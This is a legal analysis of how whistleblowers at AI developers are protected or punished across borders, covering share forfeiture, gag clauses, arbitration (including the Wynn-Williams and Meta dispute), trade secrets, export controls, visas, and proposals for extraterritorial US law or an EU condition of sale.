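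Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, used several of these routes in 2021. She sent internal documents to the SEC, gave them to the Wall Street Journal and testified to Congress. She then gave evidence to a British parliamentary committee in October and to the European Parliament in November. She had already left Facebook, so the company could not fire her.

Parliamentary privilege prevents British courts from holding witnesses liable for evidence they give to a British parliamentary committee, and an 1892 statute makes it an offence to punish them for giving it. These rules could help the London researcher, whose employer is in Britain, but would do little for the San Francisco employee, because a Californian court would not enforce a British criminal statute against a Californian employer.

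## How employers can punish or silence staff across borders

A developer can put pressure on an employee who reports a danger by dismissing them, cancelling their shares, enforcing a gag clause, suing over trade secrets or ending their work visa sponsorship. Each of these may fall under a different country's law, so an employee in London with good protection against dismissal may still have to fight the parent company in California.

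### Shares in the parent company

Staff at frontier AI developers receive much of their pay in shares or similar rights. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the median total pay of an engineer at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported figures, and about half of an engineer's pay there is in shares. Shares usually vest over several years, meaning employees become entitled to them in instalments and lose the rest when they leave.

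An employee abroad often has an employment contract with the local subsidiary and a separate share agreement with the American parent. California or Delaware law commonly governs the share agreement. The agreement may also end vesting on dismissal, even if a court later finds the dismissal unlawful in the country where the employee worked.

OpenAI went further and threatened shares that had already vested. In May 2024 it emerged that the company was pressing departing employees to sign very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms or lose these shares. Bullock and Arnold explain that anyone who signed would have had to refrain indefinitely from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign these terms and later joined the open letter on AI risks.

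After press coverage, OpenAI apologised, told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. But this was the company's own decision, and Bullock and Arnold pointed out in 2025 that any other developer could still propose similar terms.

California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from adopting or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making the disclosures it protects. This helps a small group of safety staff who want to report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but not an engineer who wants to criticise the company in public.

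### Winning in London and losing the shares

Suppose the British subsidiary dismisses the London researcher for reporting the missing safety test. The researcher earns £120,000 a year and is out of work for 18 months. The Californian parent also cancels unvested shares worth £600,000.

An employment tribunal finds the dismissal automatically unfair. The researcher's lost salary comes to £180,000. British law sets no upper limit on compensation for dismissed whistleblowers, so the tribunal could in principle add the value of the shares. The subsidiary would reply that it never promised any shares, and that the researcher gave up all claims for losing them in the agreement with the parent company.

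The waiver should not defeat the claim, because section 203 of the Employment Rights Act voids terms that limit an employee's rights under the Act. But the tribunal would still have to estimate how long the researcher would have stayed and what shares in a private company are worth. If it awarded nothing for the shares, the researcher would win but recover only 23% of the loss.

The researcher could also sue the parent, and the Court of Appeal has made this easier in England. In *Petter v EMC* (2015), an employee of a British subsidiary had received share awards from its American parent under an agreement that named the Massachusetts courts for disputes. After he left for a competitor, the parent sued him there over the awards. The judges treated the awards as part of his employment and ordered the parent to stop pursuing the Massachusetts case so that the dispute could be heard in England.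 They applied European rules that Britain has since replaced with similar ones.

An English court would still have to read the share agreement. If the agreement clearly lets the parent cancel unvested shares after any dismissal, the researcher may have no claim for breach of contract. The claim against the subsidiary therefore looks more promising, even though the parent cancelled the shares.

American remedies are uncertain too. Gitau and colleagues think employees could probably recover vested shares under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but they note that courts often treat the value of unvested shares as speculative. They also doubt that a payment of $600,000 would deter a company that spends $6 billion a year on share-based pay. They suggest letting a successful whistleblower's shares vest early, which would compensate for the loss and make reporting more attractive.

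### When local law overrides a contract

A developer can use a contract to choose the governing law, send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and forbid criticism. Local whistleblower law generally overrides such terms if it covers the employee and does not let people sign away its protection.

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids an agreement between a worker and their employer so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. Section 203 also voids terms that would keep a claim out of an employment tribunal. In 2011 the High Court applied section 203 to Bates van Winkelhof, the solicitor who worked mainly in Tanzania, and refused to make her arbitrate her whistleblowing claim first. In EU countries, the Whistleblower Directive similarly bans waivers, and the Rome I Regulation stops a choice of foreign law from removing mandatory employment protections.

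Section 43J may leave a gap for multinational companies. It covers agreements between a worker and their employer, but a gag clause may be in the share agreement with the parent company. The London researcher could cite *Petter* and argue that the parent should count as an employer for this purpose too. No court appears to have decided the point.

American law is much more favourable to arbitration. Congress has exempted claims under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but appeals courts have held that claims under Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation provision can go to arbitration. Claims under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code can too. Section 925 of the same code lets most employees who live and work in California reject a term that sends their disputes to another state or deprives them of the protection of California law. It doesn't exempt them from arbitration within California.

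American regulators restrict some gag clauses. Under SEC Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied this rule to private companies. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up whistleblower rewards.

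Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar rule to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would already prevent a developer from enforcing a gag clause against someone who has made a protected disclosure. But many employees stay silent because they do not know that a clause is unenforceable, or do not want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Banning the clause itself would also help these employees.

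These laws override a gag clause only for reports that meet their conditions, so an employee who criticizes a company's safety culture in a newspaper interview may still breach the clause.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company, now called Meta, fired her in August 2017. She signed a severance agreement with an arbitration clause and a ban on "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and its staff. *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026) alleges that she signed under duress because the company made her family's health cover and her claim for over $300,000 in business expenses depend on her signing.

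She later took allegations about Meta to the SEC, the Justice Department and Congress. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, which alleges, among other things, that the company targeted vulnerable teenage girls with advertising. Meta began arbitration just before the book came out. On 12 March an emergency arbitrator, who had not heard her side, ordered her to stop promoting the book and to stop criticising Meta.

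The arbitrator could not block the book, because its publishers had never signed the severance agreement. Macmillan told Fortune (2025) that the order had "no impact" on the publisher and did not mention the book's claims. Macmillan could therefore keep selling and advertising the book while its author could not discuss it.

Members of Congress and of the British and European parliaments had asked to speak to her, according to her lawyers. She testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025. In British courts, parliamentary privilege protects people who give evidence to Parliament, but an American arbitrator would not have to respect it. Lawmakers abroad who want her evidence therefore can't guarantee that she will be safe from a claim in the United States.

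Meta says Sarah Wynn-Williams broke a promise it had paid her to make. In a statement quoted in *'Careless People' author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026), it called her book "divorced from reality" and accused her of using the courts to sell copies. Meta puts her severance payment at $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. In 2025 the company said it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that an investigation had found her allegations of sexual harassment misleading and unfounded.

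Meta is seeking $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each breach of the agreement, according to her lawsuit. Louise Haigh, a British MP, told Parliament in September 2025 that Wynn-Williams was close to bankruptcy (RNZ, 2025). Meta replied that she had not had to pay anything yet. Wynn-Williams also says that Meta's representatives have attended and photographed her public appearances, and that the company objected when she sat silently on a panel at a British literary festival in 2026.

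She sued Meta in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026. Her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) relies partly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She argues that the order restrains her speech before anyone has decided whether the speech is lawful. Meta can answer that the amendment limits the government rather than private companies, and that she agreed to the restriction.

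Her motion also relies on a 2022 law that lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid arbitration agreements they made before the dispute arose. She signed the severance agreement after the alleged harassment, so her lawyers need to show both that the relevant dispute began later, when Meta objected to her book, and that this later dispute "relates to" the harassment. They have a reasonable case on the second point because the book describes the alleged harassment, though much of the book concerns other matters.

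In September 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan sent another former Meta employee's retaliation claim to arbitration because his lawsuit had not adequately alleged sexual harassment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025). Wynn-Williams's allegations are much more detailed. An AI-lab employee who reports a missing safety test would usually have no sexual harassment to allege, so the 2022 law would not help them.

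Federal labour law could also protect employees who speak out. Catherine Fisk, a labour law professor, told KQED that employees have had a right to criticise working conditions for 90 years. This right generally excludes supervisors, which may be why the complaint stresses that Wynn-Williams needed approval to hire people and spend money. The right also offers weak protection for warnings about a product, since a dangerous AI model is not normally a working condition.

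Wynn-Williams lives in Britain, so Meta would probably need a British court to collect any money an arbitrator ordered her to pay. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, courts normally enforce foreign arbitration awards. They may refuse if the losing side could not present its case or if enforcement would violate public policy. Wynn-Williams could argue that she was unable to present her case before the emergency order, but that argument would be much weaker against a final award made after a full hearing.

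UK whistleblower law probably would not help her, even though she lives in Britain, because she worked for Facebook in the United States. A tribunal would also probably treat a memoir sold for profit as a disclosure for personal gain.

The order still applied when Sarah Wynn-Williams gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November 2026, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. There is no known ruling on her request to lift it. In the lecture, she called for AI insiders to be protected from such agreements, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026).

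*Emily Maitlis's diary* (Maitlis, 2026) reports that from January the British government will ban non-disclosure agreements that cover up harassment or discrimination. The ban will not cover agreements that hide a dangerous model, so AI employees in Britain will still have to rely on section 43J.

### Trade secrets in American and EU law

A developer can also sue an employee for revealing trade secrets, which may include test results and the methods behind them. American and EU laws both make exceptions for whistleblowers, but on different terms.

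| | US Defend Trade Secrets Act | EU Trade Secrets Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee may reveal | A suspected violation of law | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity |
| Who may receive it | An American official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal | No fixed list |
| Required purpose | Solely to report or investigate the violation | To protect the general public interest |

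The American exception is narrower but easier to use. An employee in San Francisco who suspects a crime and gives the evidence to a lawyer in confidence can be fairly sure of immunity. The EU exception could protect someone who reveals serious misconduct that breaks no law, but that person may not know whether a judge agrees that the disclosure served the public interest until after the developer has sued.

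The Whistleblower Directive reduces this uncertainty by treating a disclosure that meets the directive's conditions as lawful under trade secrets law. It does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

Britain relies mainly on a defence that judges developed. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985), former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police had given a newspaper internal documents suggesting that the machines were inaccurate. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because faulty machines could lead to wrongful convictions, even though it did not find that the company had done anything wrong. The London researcher could make a similar argument about records showing that a model was dangerous.

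But winning that argument in England might not prevent a lawsuit in California. The American trade secrets statute applies to conduct abroad if the person is an American citizen or permanent resident, or if an act that furthered the misuse took place in the United States. The developer could argue that downloading files from a Californian server is such an act. The American immunity would not cover a disclosure to a British regulator, so the researcher could need separate defences in two countries for sending the same file.

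### When sending evidence abroad is a crime

Some disclosures can lead to prison, in addition to the financial cost of trade secret lawsuits. American export control rules restrict certain technical information as well as goods. Emailing such information to Brussels counts as an export, and so can showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States. A deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison, and the rules contain no general exception for whistleblowers.

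Most safety records are probably not subject to these controls, but a test report that explains how a model helped to design a pathogen or a missile component might be. In January 2025 the US government also introduced controls on the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw those controls. Whistleblowers rarely need to send weights, and doing so would be very unwise.

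Classified contracts, such as Google's agreement with the Pentagon, create a greater danger because some evidence of wrongdoing may itself be secret. An engineer who sends classified material to a journalist or the EU's AI Office risks prosecution, even if the allegation is true. To report it lawfully, the engineer would have to go to someone with the right clearance, such as the Pentagon's inspector general. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 also covers government contractors and has no public interest defence, and Chinese state secrets law is even harsher.

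Data protection law matters if the evidence contains personal information, such as users' conversations with a model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. In Britain, it is a crime to knowingly disclose such data without the consent of the company responsible for it, although it is a defence that the disclosure was justified in the public interest. Removing names and conversations that the authority receiving the evidence does not need is a sensible precaution.

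These offences can also remove a British whistleblower's employment protection. Under section 43B(3) of the Employment Rights Act, a disclosure does not qualify for protection if the person commits an offence by making it. The London researcher could therefore have a strong case if they reported the missing test in words, but lose it if they attached a file that British law forbids exporting without a licence.

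### Visas and the San Francisco employee

Dismissal can force a foreign employee to leave the United States. Suppose the San Francisco employee, an Indian citizen, has an H-1B visa, the most common type for skilled workers at AI companies. The employee may stay only while working for a sponsoring employer. After a dismissal, they normally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. The authorities can shorten this period.

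Sixty days is very little time for a whistleblower whose former employer may be giving them bad references. Most retaliation cases last far longer, and the federal AI bill would give the Department of Labor three times as long before an employee could go to court.

An employee whom a developer transferred from its Bengaluru office on an L-1 visa is in a worse position. The L-1 is for transfers within a company, so another employer would have to obtain a different visa. Indian citizens also often wait many years for permanent residence, and losing a job can lengthen the wait.

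Current law offers these workers limited help. Federal immigration rules protect H-1B workers who report breaches of the visa programme, such as underpayment, but not those who warn about an AI model. California forbids employers to threaten workers over their immigration status to punish them for using their rights. But an employer that dismisses an H-1B worker must notify the federal authorities, so it can start the 60-day grace period without making a threat.

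Gitau and colleagues propose treating it as retaliation when an employer withdraws a visa petition because of a protected report. A worker who made a credible case, with documents showing the report and what the employer did next, would receive permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years. The government could renew both while the complaint was pending. The proposal follows the POWER Act, an earlier bill to protect immigrant workers in labour disputes.

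Ganz and Koch's best-practice guide, published the same month, would instead grant temporary lawful presence if there is reasonable cause to believe that the "disclosed behaviour occurred". Read literally, this requires evidence of the reported wrongdoing rather than of retaliation. An employee who honestly but mistakenly reported a breach could then win a retaliation case and still have to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues' test is better because it concerns retaliation, which is the harm the visa protection is meant to prevent.

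Opponents could object that either proposal would encourage workers who expect to lose their jobs to make weak reports so they can stay in the country. Requiring documents reduces this risk but does not remove it. Immigration officials would also have to judge quickly whether an AI developer had retaliated, perhaps before any labour investigator had looked at the case.

Until Congress acts, the San Francisco employee should try to keep the job while the dispute continues. If the report about the missing test identifies a suspected breach of American law, section 1102.5 protects it. California presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this. A court that finds reasonable cause can also order the developer to suspend the dismissal well before a final judgment. An arbitration agreement does not necessarily prevent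 such a temporary order.

If the court refuses and no other employer offers sponsorship, the employee may have to go back to India within 60 days. They could continue the case from there and might eventually win compensation. But a judgment ordering the developer to rehire them would be of little use until the federal government approved another visa.

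## Proposals to make national laws protect staff abroad

The law of the developer's home country would better protect the Montreal engineer and the Zurich researcher if it covered the developer's staff everywhere. Lawyers have proposed this for American securities law since at least 2009, but recent proposals for AI legislation mostly leave it out.

The best-practice guide that Ganz and Koch published in July 2026 makes recommendations for several groups that existing laws leave out, but none for staff who work abroad. Besides its visa proposal, it recommends protecting outside organisations that evaluate models and setting fines as a share of the developer's revenue.

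Gitau and colleagues do not ask for protection abroad in their amendments to the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act either. One amendment would help with part of the problem by treating as an employer any organisation that can influence a person's work for the developer under a written contract, even if it does not pay that person. A Californian parent company whose managers direct the London researcher could then count as the researcher's employer. But American judges would still presume that the act does not apply in London.

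### Supporters and opponents

Vega (2009), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Culture of Bribery*, argued that employees overseas should be able to sue employers who punish them for reporting or opposing the bribery of foreign officials. Mileti (2014), in *Why Dodd–Frank's Whistleblower Provision Blows*, asked Congress to extend Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation to other countries, but only for American citizens who work for American-controlled companies.

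Campaign groups have tried to get a similar result from existing law. William Villanueva ran a Colombian subsidiary of Core Laboratories, a listed company based in Houston, and lost his job after warning executives about suspected wrongdoing. The Employment Law Group, a law firm, supported him before the Labor Department's review board, along with the National Whistleblower Center and an association of employment lawyers. They argued that section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers staff of overseas subsidiaries if they email their warnings to the United States and the company decides there to fire them. The board ruled against Villanueva in 2011. An appeals court upheld the result in 2014 for a different reason, that he had reported breaches of Colombian rather than American law.

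Employers' organisations have opposed extending American employment law abroad. When the Supreme Court considered in 1991 whether discrimination law applied overseas, the Equal Employment Advisory Council and the Society for Human Resources Management filed briefs for the employer. The American Civil Liberties Union and the US government supported the employee.

### The argument for protection abroad

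The case for extending the home country's law has five steps:

1. A dangerous model can harm people in many countries.
2. Staff in several of the developer's offices may know about the danger.
3. The law where they work often fails to protect them.
4. The parent company's home country has power over the parent.
5. That country's law should therefore protect the group's staff everywhere.

Hardly anyone would dispute that a model can harm people in many countries, but this gives all of those countries a reason to act, not only the parent company's home country. Garvey lost with a similar argument about American investors, but he was arguing about what an existing statute meant, and Congress can write a new one. According to Mileti, the accepted grounds for regulating conduct abroad include effects inside a state's territory and the conduct of its own citizens. A law that binds a Californian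 parent company can rely on both, although a dismissal in Zurich affects Americans only indirectly, by suppressing a warning.

One objection to the second step is that staff at head office can report the problem themselves. In the test case, the San Francisco employee knows as much about the missing safety test as anyone abroad. But in Villanueva's case, lawyers for the National Whistleblowers Center argued that protection would not work if dishonest companies could move their sensitive work overseas, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *NWC amicus seeks SOX protection for international whistleblowers*.

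There is no sign that an AI developer has chosen an office location for this reason, and the supply of researchers is a more likely motive. But the motive makes little difference to what the authorities find out. If a developer's evaluation team is in London or Zurich, perhaps nobody in San Francisco has seen a worrying result.

It is harder to show that better protection would produce more warnings. Mileti reports that the SEC received 324 tips from abroad in 2012, about 11% of the total, and 404 in 2013. People abroad therefore have information that American authorities want, but many already report it even though American law is unlikely to protect them. Mileti also cites a study in which about 40% of employees who witnessed misconduct did not report it. The study covers employees in general, so it does not show how many people abroad would speak up if the law changed.

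### Staff who already have good local protection

The third step is true only in some countries. The London researcher and the Dublin analyst already have a better claim under local law than American law is likely to give them. In 1991 the Arabian American Oil Company argued similarly that many nations had adopted their own laws against discrimination or joined treaties on the subject, and that Congress could not have meant to impose the American method on them.

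But local protection is poor in many places. Just Security's *Blowing the Transatlantic Whistle* points out that many countries where securities violations take place have no whistleblower law, and that China prosecutes whistleblowers. Switzerland offers only a small remedy. Suppose the Zurich researcher earns 20,000 francs a month and is out of work for a year after being dismissed. Swiss law allows at most 120,000 francs in compensation, half of the lost pay. The double back pay in the federal AI bill would come to 480,000 francs.

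The size of that difference also explains why employers worry that staff would choose whichever court awards the most. A London researcher with a valid British claim might also sue in California to press the developer to settle. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring courts to deduct any compensation the employee has already received, or by making the employee choose one country's courts. It could also allow an American claim only where local law offers no comparable remedy. That last option would fit the third step most closely, but a deduction is simpler because it would avoid starting many cases with a long dispute about whether, for example, Quebec's dismissal law is comparable.

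### Enforcement and evidence

The fourth step is partly sound, because a Californian court can give orders to a Californian company, but the court has much less power over witnesses and documents abroad. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, so an American labour investigator would need permission to question the researcher's colleagues in Zurich. France has a "blocking statute" that, according to Just Security, forbids people to disclose financial information for use in foreign proceedings.

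These obstacles probably matter less for an AI developer than for most multinationals. If managers in California ordered the dismissal, their messages, the parent's money and the researcher's lost shares are all there. A court could order the parent to pay compensation and restore the shares without help from Switzerland. Reinstating the researcher would be harder, since the court would have to make the parent instruct its Swiss company to do so.

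The bigger weakness is that extending a law abroad helps only if the home country has a good law. If Congress extended only section 806 and Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation, the Zurich researcher could report securities fraud more safely but would gain no protection for warning about a dangerous model. A Chinese developer's staff in Singapore would gain even less from an extension of Chinese law.

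### Respect for other countries' choices

A country may also have good reasons not to use the power it has. The trial court in *Liu v. Siemens* worried about "an intrusion into the employment law of a foreign nation" (quoted in Just Security). An American statute would give some people in Zurich rights that the Swiss parliament has repeatedly refused to create.

However, two laws can differ without conflicting. Swiss law limits what a dismissed whistleblower can recover, but it does not require anyone to dismiss them. A developer in Zurich can obey both countries' laws by not retaliating.

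Minimum wage laws are harder to extend abroad, and Congress expressly excluded work abroad from the federal law on wages and overtime. Mileti quotes the explanation that American standards would usually be inconsistent with local conditions and the level of the local economy. A ban on retaliation depends far less on local prices and productivity, so it is better suited to use abroad.

Other governments could copy an American law against retaliation abroad. China could give employees of Chinese companies in California an extra legal claim if their employer punished them for giving a warning, which would do little harm. Chinese secrecy law is dangerous because it punishes people for speaking, and the American law would give China no new excuse to do that.

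Conflicts between national laws are more likely to arise over the report than over the dismissal. Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to reveal business secrets to a foreign authority. Even if American law protected the Zurich researcher's job after a report to the SEC, Swiss prosecutors could still charge the researcher for making it. Congress cannot remove this risk alone, but it could reduce it by also protecting reports to managers, so that nobody has to send secrets abroad to qualify for protection.

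The cost to employers is a weaker objection. Even a company that never retaliates would have to train managers in every office and defend itself against some baseless claims. Large developers can easily afford this. Congress could exempt companies that may not be able to, such as a start-up with three engineers abroad, by setting a revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53.

The argument justifies adding to local law, which is often better, rather than replacing it. Staff abroad would gain an extra claim against a parent company that controls their work, with some allowance for real conflicts of law.

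### An express clause

The simplest way to overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality is to write one sentence into the statute. For example, § 1513(d) of the U.S. Code, in the section titled *Retaliating against a witness, victim, or an informant*, reads, "There is extraterritorial Federal jurisdiction over an offense under this section."

Subsection (e) of the same section makes some retaliation against whistleblowers a crime. It is an offence to knowingly take harmful action against someone, with intent to retaliate, because they gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. Harmful action includes interfering with a person's job or livelihood. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison. The section has no citizenship requirement and does not require the employer to be a listed company.

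Section 1513 therefore already gives the Montreal engineer some protection. If the engineer tells the FBI that the developer lied to investors about the missing test, and a manager at the Canadian subsidiary fires the engineer for it, the manager may have committed a crime under US law, even though the firing took place in Montreal. But only a federal prosecutor could bring the case, and the manager would have to be in the United States or sent there for trial. The engineer would not get the job back or receive compensation under the section.

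The offence also covers few of the reports that AI staff are likely to make. It does not cover warnings to a supervisor or warnings about dangers that involve no federal offence. The information must be truthful, so an honest mistake may not qualify. Gitau and colleagues add that the section would not cover a report to Congress or an Attorney General. That seems right for a state Attorney General, but more doubtful for the federal one, who oversees federal prosecutors.

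In *Daramola*, the Ninth Circuit contrasted subsection (d), which provides for extraterritorial jurisdiction, with section 806, which has no such provision. But the amendment history in the U.S. Code shows that this provision was already in place when Congress added the crime of retaliation to the same section in 2002. Congress may have given that crime its wide reach without thinking about it, which would make the contrast a little weaker as evidence of what Congress wanted.

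Ganz and Koch recommend subsection (e) as a model for criminal penalties against officers, directors and managers who retaliate. They do not mention subsection (d), although a new offence without a similar provision would probably not apply abroad. Gitau and colleagues propose up to one year in prison for wilful retaliation, and up to five if the employee had disclosed a serious public danger. They would also fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, so a company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million. Although the fine is based on worldwide revenue, it would punish retaliation abroad only if the underlying ban applied there.

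Congress could add a sentence like subsection (d) to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The sentence would need limits, because the bill covers any business that affects American commerce. In 1991 the Supreme Court worried that, without a clear limit, American discrimination law might bind a French employer of an American in France. A whistleblower clause with no limits could similarly bind a French AI company with no office in the United States.

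### The 1991 amendment to discrimination law

Congress has already solved much of this drafting problem in discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Boureslan, an American citizen born in Lebanon, joined an oil company's Houston subsidiary in 1979 and moved a year later, at his own request, to the parent company in Saudi Arabia. He said the company harassed him and fired him in 1984 because of his race, religion and national origin.

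In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that Title VII did not protect Americans working abroad. The employee, Boureslan, relied on the statute's broad definition of commerce, which included trade between a state "and any place outside thereof". The majority called this "boilerplate" found in many laws, and said courts had applied none of them overseas. It also noted that Title VII had no rules on conflicts with foreign law, and that the agency enforcing it could demand evidence only from within the United States.

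Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the majority had turned a presumption into a demand for an explicit statement. He would have considered all the evidence of Congress's intent, and he found it clear that Congress had meant to protect Americans abroad.

The majority invited Congress to change the law, and Congress did so in under eight months. It followed its approach from 1984, when it extended the ban on age discrimination to Americans abroad after a similar defeat in court. The amended statute, set out in the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–1. Exemption* and the definitions before it, has three main features.

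Title VII protects American citizens who work abroad, but not non-citizens who do, even if they are U.S. permanent residents.

**Control.** If an American employer controls a company incorporated abroad, the law presumes that the American employer is responsible for that company's discrimination. Four factors determine control:

- how far the two companies' operations are interrelated;
- whether they have common management;
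- whether one of them centrally controls labour relations;
- whether they have common ownership or financial control.

A foreign employer that no American employer controls is exempt for its operations abroad.

An employer may do something that Title VII forbids if obeying Title VII would break the law of the country where the employee works. *Employee Rights When Working for Multinational Employers*, guidance from the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, gives the example of a country whose law forbids women to supervise men. An American employer there could refuse to promote a woman to branch manager. But it could not send an older worker to a country with a mandatory retirement age in order to force that worker to retire.

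*Mahoney v. RFE/RL* shows how the defence works. An American broadcaster in Munich had agreed with its German unions that staff must retire at 65. German courts held that the broadcaster could not exempt its American staff, so it dismissed them at 65. They sued under American age discrimination law, which has the same defence. They lost in 1995 because keeping them would have broken German law.

A developer could rarely use this defence against a whistleblower, because it would have to show that local law required it to dismiss or demote the employee. A foreign secrecy law that punishes the employee for speaking does not normally require the employer to do either.

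The control test would also apply well to AI developers. A Californian parent company that wholly owns a British subsidiary, chooses its managers and sets its staff policies would clearly control it. The test might work less well for someone whose formal employer is an independent employer of record, because the developer does not own that firm. Gitau and colleagues propose wording based on influence over the person's work, which would cover this case better.

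### Why citizenship is the wrong test for whistleblowers

The exclusion of non-citizens had a reasonable purpose in discrimination law. In the Boureslan case, the Justice Department explained that Title VII's wording was meant to give Americans abroad much the same protection from American employers as they had at home, and to avoid the difficulties of applying American law to foreign nationals in foreign states.

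Discrimination law exists mainly to protect the person discriminated against, so a government may reasonably put its own citizens first. Whistleblower law is also meant to bring information to the authorities, and a foreigner's warning is just as useful as a citizen's. Limiting protection to citizens would exclude most of a developer's staff in London, Montreal and Zurich, perhaps including the people who know most about the danger.

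Mileti's proposal for Dodd-Frank has this defect because it copies the citizenship rule. It would remove the territorial obstacle for Garvey, an American at an American-controlled company, but not for Daramola, who is Canadian. It also would not have been enough to protect Khaled Asadi, an American whom GE Energy had moved to Jordan, because it would extend where the law applies without changing which reports the law protects. Asadi reported suspected bribery only to his managers, and an appeals court held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not gone to the SEC.

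Frantz (2005), in *International Employment*, proposed widening discrimination law to protect permanent residents as well as citizens who work abroad for American employers, regardless of foreign labour law. Covering permanent residents would be an improvement, but it would still leave out a Swiss citizen who had never lived in the United States. Disregarding foreign labour law seems unwise, because an employer could then be penalised in one country for obeying the law of another.

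Title VII also forbids retaliation against people who complain about discrimination. An American who works for the developer in Montreal can therefore sue under American law if the company fires them for reporting sexual harassment, but probably has no American claim if it fires them for reporting that nobody tested a dangerous model.

### Freedom from retaliation as a condition of sale

A third approach would work whatever the parent's home country. A government could let a developer sell a model in its market only if the developer and its subsidiaries do not retaliate, anywhere in the world, against people who report dangers from that model. The EU could add this duty to the AI Act, which already binds foreign developers that put models on the EU market. The rule would cover an American developer's staff in San Francisco and a Chinese developer's staff in Singapore, as long as those developers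 sold their models in the EU.

Governments already set conditions on how companies make products abroad. American customs law has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, and a similar EU ban is due to apply from December 2027. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

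The EU has also taken a small step in this direction for AI. Under its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, one sign that a company has a healthy attitude to risk is that it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. This provision is much weaker than a binding condition of sale, but it does not distinguish between staff in Europe and elsewhere.

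A binding condition could require the developer to promise the regulator that it will not retaliate and to tell all its staff how to complain. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the regulator from any country. The regulator would ask the developer for its records and reasons. If the explanation was unconvincing, the regulator could fine the developer, order it to compensate the employee or, in an extreme case, stop sales of the model.

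The threat to stop sales is not very credible, because a regulator is unlikely to withdraw a model that millions of people use over one disputed dismissal. Fines would be more realistic. The AI Act already allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, for providers of general-purpose models that break its rules. But fines go to the authorities, so unless the law also provides for compensation, regulators in Brussels could agree with the Zurich researcher and the researcher would still receive no money.

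The regulator would also have to judge why a developer in California had dismissed someone in Switzerland, perhaps without being able to question any of its managers. Legislators could make the developer prove its reasons, as the Whistleblower Directive does. The regulator could then rule against the developer if it refused to produce records.

Developers and their governments would probably resist the condition. A developer could keep its best model out of a small market, so the condition would work better for the EU than for Switzerland alone. The condition would not cover models developers use only internally. Other countries might challenge the rule under trade agreements, and the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules it considers unfair to American companies. The EU's position would be stronger if it applied the same condition to European developers.

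Conditions on market access also raise a more serious version of the worry about China. A government with a large market could demand that developers dismiss staff who criticise it. Two governments could then impose incompatible conditions on the same company. This risk exists whether or not the EU acts, but democratic governments would find it harder to object if they also used market access to control employment abroad.

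### London, Montreal and Zurich under each design

Suppose Congress passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with either a clause expressly covering all staff of American-controlled companies or a copy of the 1991 rules. Alternatively, suppose the EU adopts a condition of sale that carries fines but no compensation. The three employees are British, Canadian and Swiss, and each has made a report that the relevant law protects.

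| Employee | Express clause | Copy of the 1991 rules | EU condition of sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| London researcher | An American claim as well as a strong British one | No American claim | The developer risks a fine, but the researcher must seek compensation in Britain |
| Montreal engineer | An American claim, even with less than two years' service | No American claim | The developer risks a fine, but the engineer may have no remedy with less than two years' service |
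| Zurich researcher | An American claim that could be worth several times the Swiss maximum | No American claim | The developer risks a fine, but Swiss law still limits compensation to six months' pay |

An American citizen in any of the three offices would have a claim under the 1991 rules. Two colleagues in Zurich who lost their jobs after reporting the same missing test could therefore have quite different rights because only one is American.

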